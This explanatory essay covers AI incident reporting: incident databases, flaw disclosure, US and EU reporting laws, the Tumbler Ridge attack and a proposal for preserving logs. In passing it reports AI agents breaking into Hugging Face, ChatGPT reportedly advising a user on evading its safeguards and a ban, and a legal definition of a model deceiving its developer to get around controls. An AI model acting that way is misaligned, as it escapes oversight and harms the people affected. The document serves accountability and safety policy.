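The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how its editors decide what to include. There must be a specific event in which someone alleges harm or near harm, and the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors check that the entry matches its source but don't decide whether the allegation is true, so many titles include the word "reportedly".

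The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, which excludes most of what classifiers catch. The database can include a case where a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who cloned a relative's voice, but usually not one where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a classifier blocked a request for malware, for example, the request would be in an archive of flagged interactions but not in the AIID.

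The submission form asks for a source's web address, title, author, dates and full text. Editors then add a description of about 500 characters and name the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the AI system. There are no separate fields for the prompt, the response, the classifier's score or the action the company took. The source may include some of this information, especially if it is a court filing that quotes the chat.

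### The main public collections

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including the four below. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, mainly covers weaknesses in AI systems.

| Collection | Where entries come from | What it accepts | Fields on the reporting form | Published? |
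|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' own searches | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19, of which 7 required | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News articles, processed by software | Incidents and hazards | 29, of which 7 required | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Reports about any AI system | Incidents | 53, of which 15 required | No, but MITRE shares reports with other organisations |
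| AVID | Reports about any AI system | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13 to 19, of which 6 required | Yes |

A longer form can give investigators more information, but it also discourages people from finishing it. Of these four, only the AIID lets people report anonymously.

The AIID had more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618. This growth depends partly on which events journalists cover and which ones editors look for, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI causes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the editor's search of local news in Kosovo for events the international press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. For the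 previous roundup, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across south-eastern Europe.

Only 11 of the 148 incidents are in the group for chatbots and violence, self-harm or similar risks. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Most of their conversations may not have made anything worse, but a database with a few dozen such cases a year can't show how common the harm is. It is even less able to measure harms that are unlikely to make the news, such as a classifier blocking a vet's request for help.

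The OECD's monitor relies on news too, and software writes its summaries and chooses its labels. It lists a case from May 2026 in which a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to the court's AI system in a legal document. The AIID also lists this case, as Incident 1497, so adding the two collections together to estimate a total would count it twice.

Entries can also appear long after the event. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added a school stabbing that took place in Pirkkala, Finland, on May 20, 2025. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Under a 30-day retention period, the related monitoring logs would have been deleted long before a researcher could learn of the stabbing from the database.

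### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

A flaw report describes something wrong with an AI system, such as a jailbreak, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Software companies have received similar reports of security holes for decades. Longpre (2024) complained in a talk to AI safety researchers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that AI had nothing comparable. Someone who found an attack that worked on several companies' models might not know whom to tell.

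In 2025 Longpre led a proposal by more than 30 researchers for AI companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose what they found, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. At the time, some people were posting jailbreaks on social media, where anyone could copy them, and others were reporting them to only one of the affected companies.

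Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and then built FLARE-AI, an online form that puts part of this into practice. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, but the person can fill in up to 30. The form then produces a standard machine-readable file, and the person chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive it.

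If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form doesn't accept the submission and directs the person to the right authority. Sending such material can be a crime, even as evidence. The AIID was the only one of the 12 existing systems that offered guidance on this.

The AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they needed the model's name and version, the product through which the person had used it and the person's location. These details would also help a company find the relevant logs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports itself, so each recipient decides how long to keep them. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

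### Reports that the law requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require serious harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain dangerous behaviour. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

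New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet the reporting duty in Article 55.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
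| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 | In use; the duty under Article 55 has applied since August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one has occurred | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
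| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in an emergency | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in an emergency | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
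| Duty to keep evidence | None for incident logs | None in the reporting rules | Company must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authority | Incident documentation for at least five years |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals, due from January 2027 | Anonymised totals, due from January 2028 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |

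An incident report to California has to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law's only five-year record-keeping rule covers the unredacted versions of documents that companies publish about their safety practices. A company could therefore report an incident on time and delete the related conversations on its normal schedule, unless another duty, such as a legal hold, prevented it.

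Members of the public can also use Cal OES's reporting portal. The office must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to lawmakers may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The office's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's list of agency reports.

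New York will also keep its reports confidential. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, says the state's freedom-of-information law won't apply to the reports, even after the office passes them to another government body. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, so New York's faster deadline won't bring in many smaller incidents.

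California's law missed an important case in its first year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. The public learned far more from the voluntary METR investigation than it could have from a confidential filing.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that California still had to make sure the government received enough information about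 serious incidents.

The EU code comes closest to connecting incident reports with logs. A signatory's report should describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any failure of the safeguards. A company would struggle to do this if it had deleted the conversation. But the code is voluntary, and a company can keep a description for five years without keeping the full text.

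### Tumbler Ridge, from flag to public record

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The public learned the details gradually, over most of a year.

| When | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's system flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police | OpenAI |
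| After the ban | The attacker used a second account | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| February 2026 | The attack took place | The public |
| After the attacker's name became public | OpenAI found the second account and disclosed it in a letter to Canada's AI minister | OpenAI, then the government and the public |
| September 2026 | The magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's chats | The public |

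The classifier and the reviewers both worked correctly under OpenAI's rules at the time. The failures came from the threshold for referring an account to the police and from the company's inability to recognise someone it had already banned. OpenAI has since changed the threshold and would now refer the same account.

According to The Canadian Press's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the chats published in September appeared to show ChatGPT discussing violence at length and suggesting how to avoid its own safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) added that the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. If so, the model was also helping the shooter get around the company's enforcement, which a report about the June flag alone wouldn't have revealed.

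Outsiders can't easily check this. *Mother Jones* didn't disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist behind the story was still trying to get answers from OpenAI. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a further media report, again as an allegation. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the attack, and a court may eventually establish which chats are authentic and complete.

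The published chats also don't show what OpenAI kept, since a copy could have come from somewhere else, such as the attacker's devices. A 30-day limit starting with the ban would have removed the flagged text about seven months before the attack, while a two-year limit like Anthropic's would have preserved it.

None of the American reporting laws would have required a report about this case. Eight deaths are far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that answers a user's questions hasn't escaped human control. The AIID's criteria are much broader and can include an attack of this kind, but its editors have to rely on public news stories.

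### What aviation does differently

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to help aviation learn from mistakes that didn't end in disaster. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff report unsafe events, including their own errors. NASA's analysts can call them for more details. The analysts then remove identifying information and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

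Aviation staff have good reason to report their mistakes to NASA. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA also has no power to punish anyone, so staff don't have to report their mistakes directly to the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

A similar system for AI could collect reports from engineers and content reviewers. A reviewer who thought the company should have told the police about a banned account could report that before anyone was harmed. If many reviewers raised the same concern, the company or a regulator could reconsider the threshold for contacting the police before someone died. The body receiving the reports would have to protect the user as well as the reviewer, because a summary of a disturbing conversation can identify the user.

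Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens in either field, and aviation investigators don't rely on them after a crash. US regulations (49 CFR 830.10) require an airline to preserve flight recordings and maintenance records after an accident or serious incident until the National Transportation Safety Board takes or releases them. The airline doesn't have to store every recording forever, because the duty begins only when such an event occurs.

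### Using an incident number to preserve logs

An incident number could trigger the same duty for AI companies. It could work like this:

1. An authority receives a credible report of harm, gives it a number, and sends the company a notice with the product, the dates and any details that could identify the account.
2. The company looks for that account and any others it believes belong to the same person. It copies the conversations along with the classifier scores, the thresholds then in force, the reviewers' decisions and the action taken.
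3. The company locks the copy away from its other data. It sends the authority a receipt with the number of records, the dates they cover and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.
4. Researchers quote the incident number when they apply for access. The authority renews the hold if the case is still open, and otherwise lets the company delete the copy.

A public database would need to show only the number, not the conversation. If a business customer holds the text, the authority would have to notify the customer too.

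The hold has to begin when the company learns of the harm, without waiting for a formal report. Suppose a conversation leads to an injury 20 days later and the company finds out that day. California's 15-day reporting deadline would fall on day 35, but a log kept for only 30 days would be deleted on day 30. When harm surfaces months later, as with Tumbler Ridge, even an immediate hold would come after the log was deleted, so companies would also need to keep the records of their most serious bans for longer.

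The power to start a hold needs limits. If anyone could start one by filling in a web form, an abusive former partner could have someone's private chats preserved. An authority should check that the report is credible, and the hold should expire after, say, 90 days unless the authority renews it. The person whose chats are preserved should normally be told, unless this would endanger someone or obstruct an investigation.

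Such a system wouldn't require much storage. At the AIID's recent pace of 11 chatbot incidents in three months, there would be about 44 a year across all companies. If each involved 1,000 conversations, the system would store 44,000 a year, fewer than the provider in the earlier example flags in half a day.

Researchers would also need logs from people who did no harm, or they couldn't tell which warning signs matter. For each incident, the company could preserve the records of ten randomly chosen accounts that it had banned for the same reason in the same month. This is a case-control study, a method that epidemiologists use for rare diseases. It compares the two groups with an odds ratio:

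OR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of incident accounts with and without a warning sign, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for the comparison accounts. Suppose the sign is that the user opened a second account after a ban. If 12 of 20 attackers had done this, compared with 20 of 200 other banned users, the odds ratio would be (12 / 8) / (20 / 180), or 13.5.

This would be a strong association, but attacks are so rare that it wouldn't justify reporting every returning user to the police. If one banned user in 10,000 went on to attack someone, and the same proportions held, only about six in 10,000 returning users would attack someone. A company could reasonably use the sign to decide whose conversations a person should read next.
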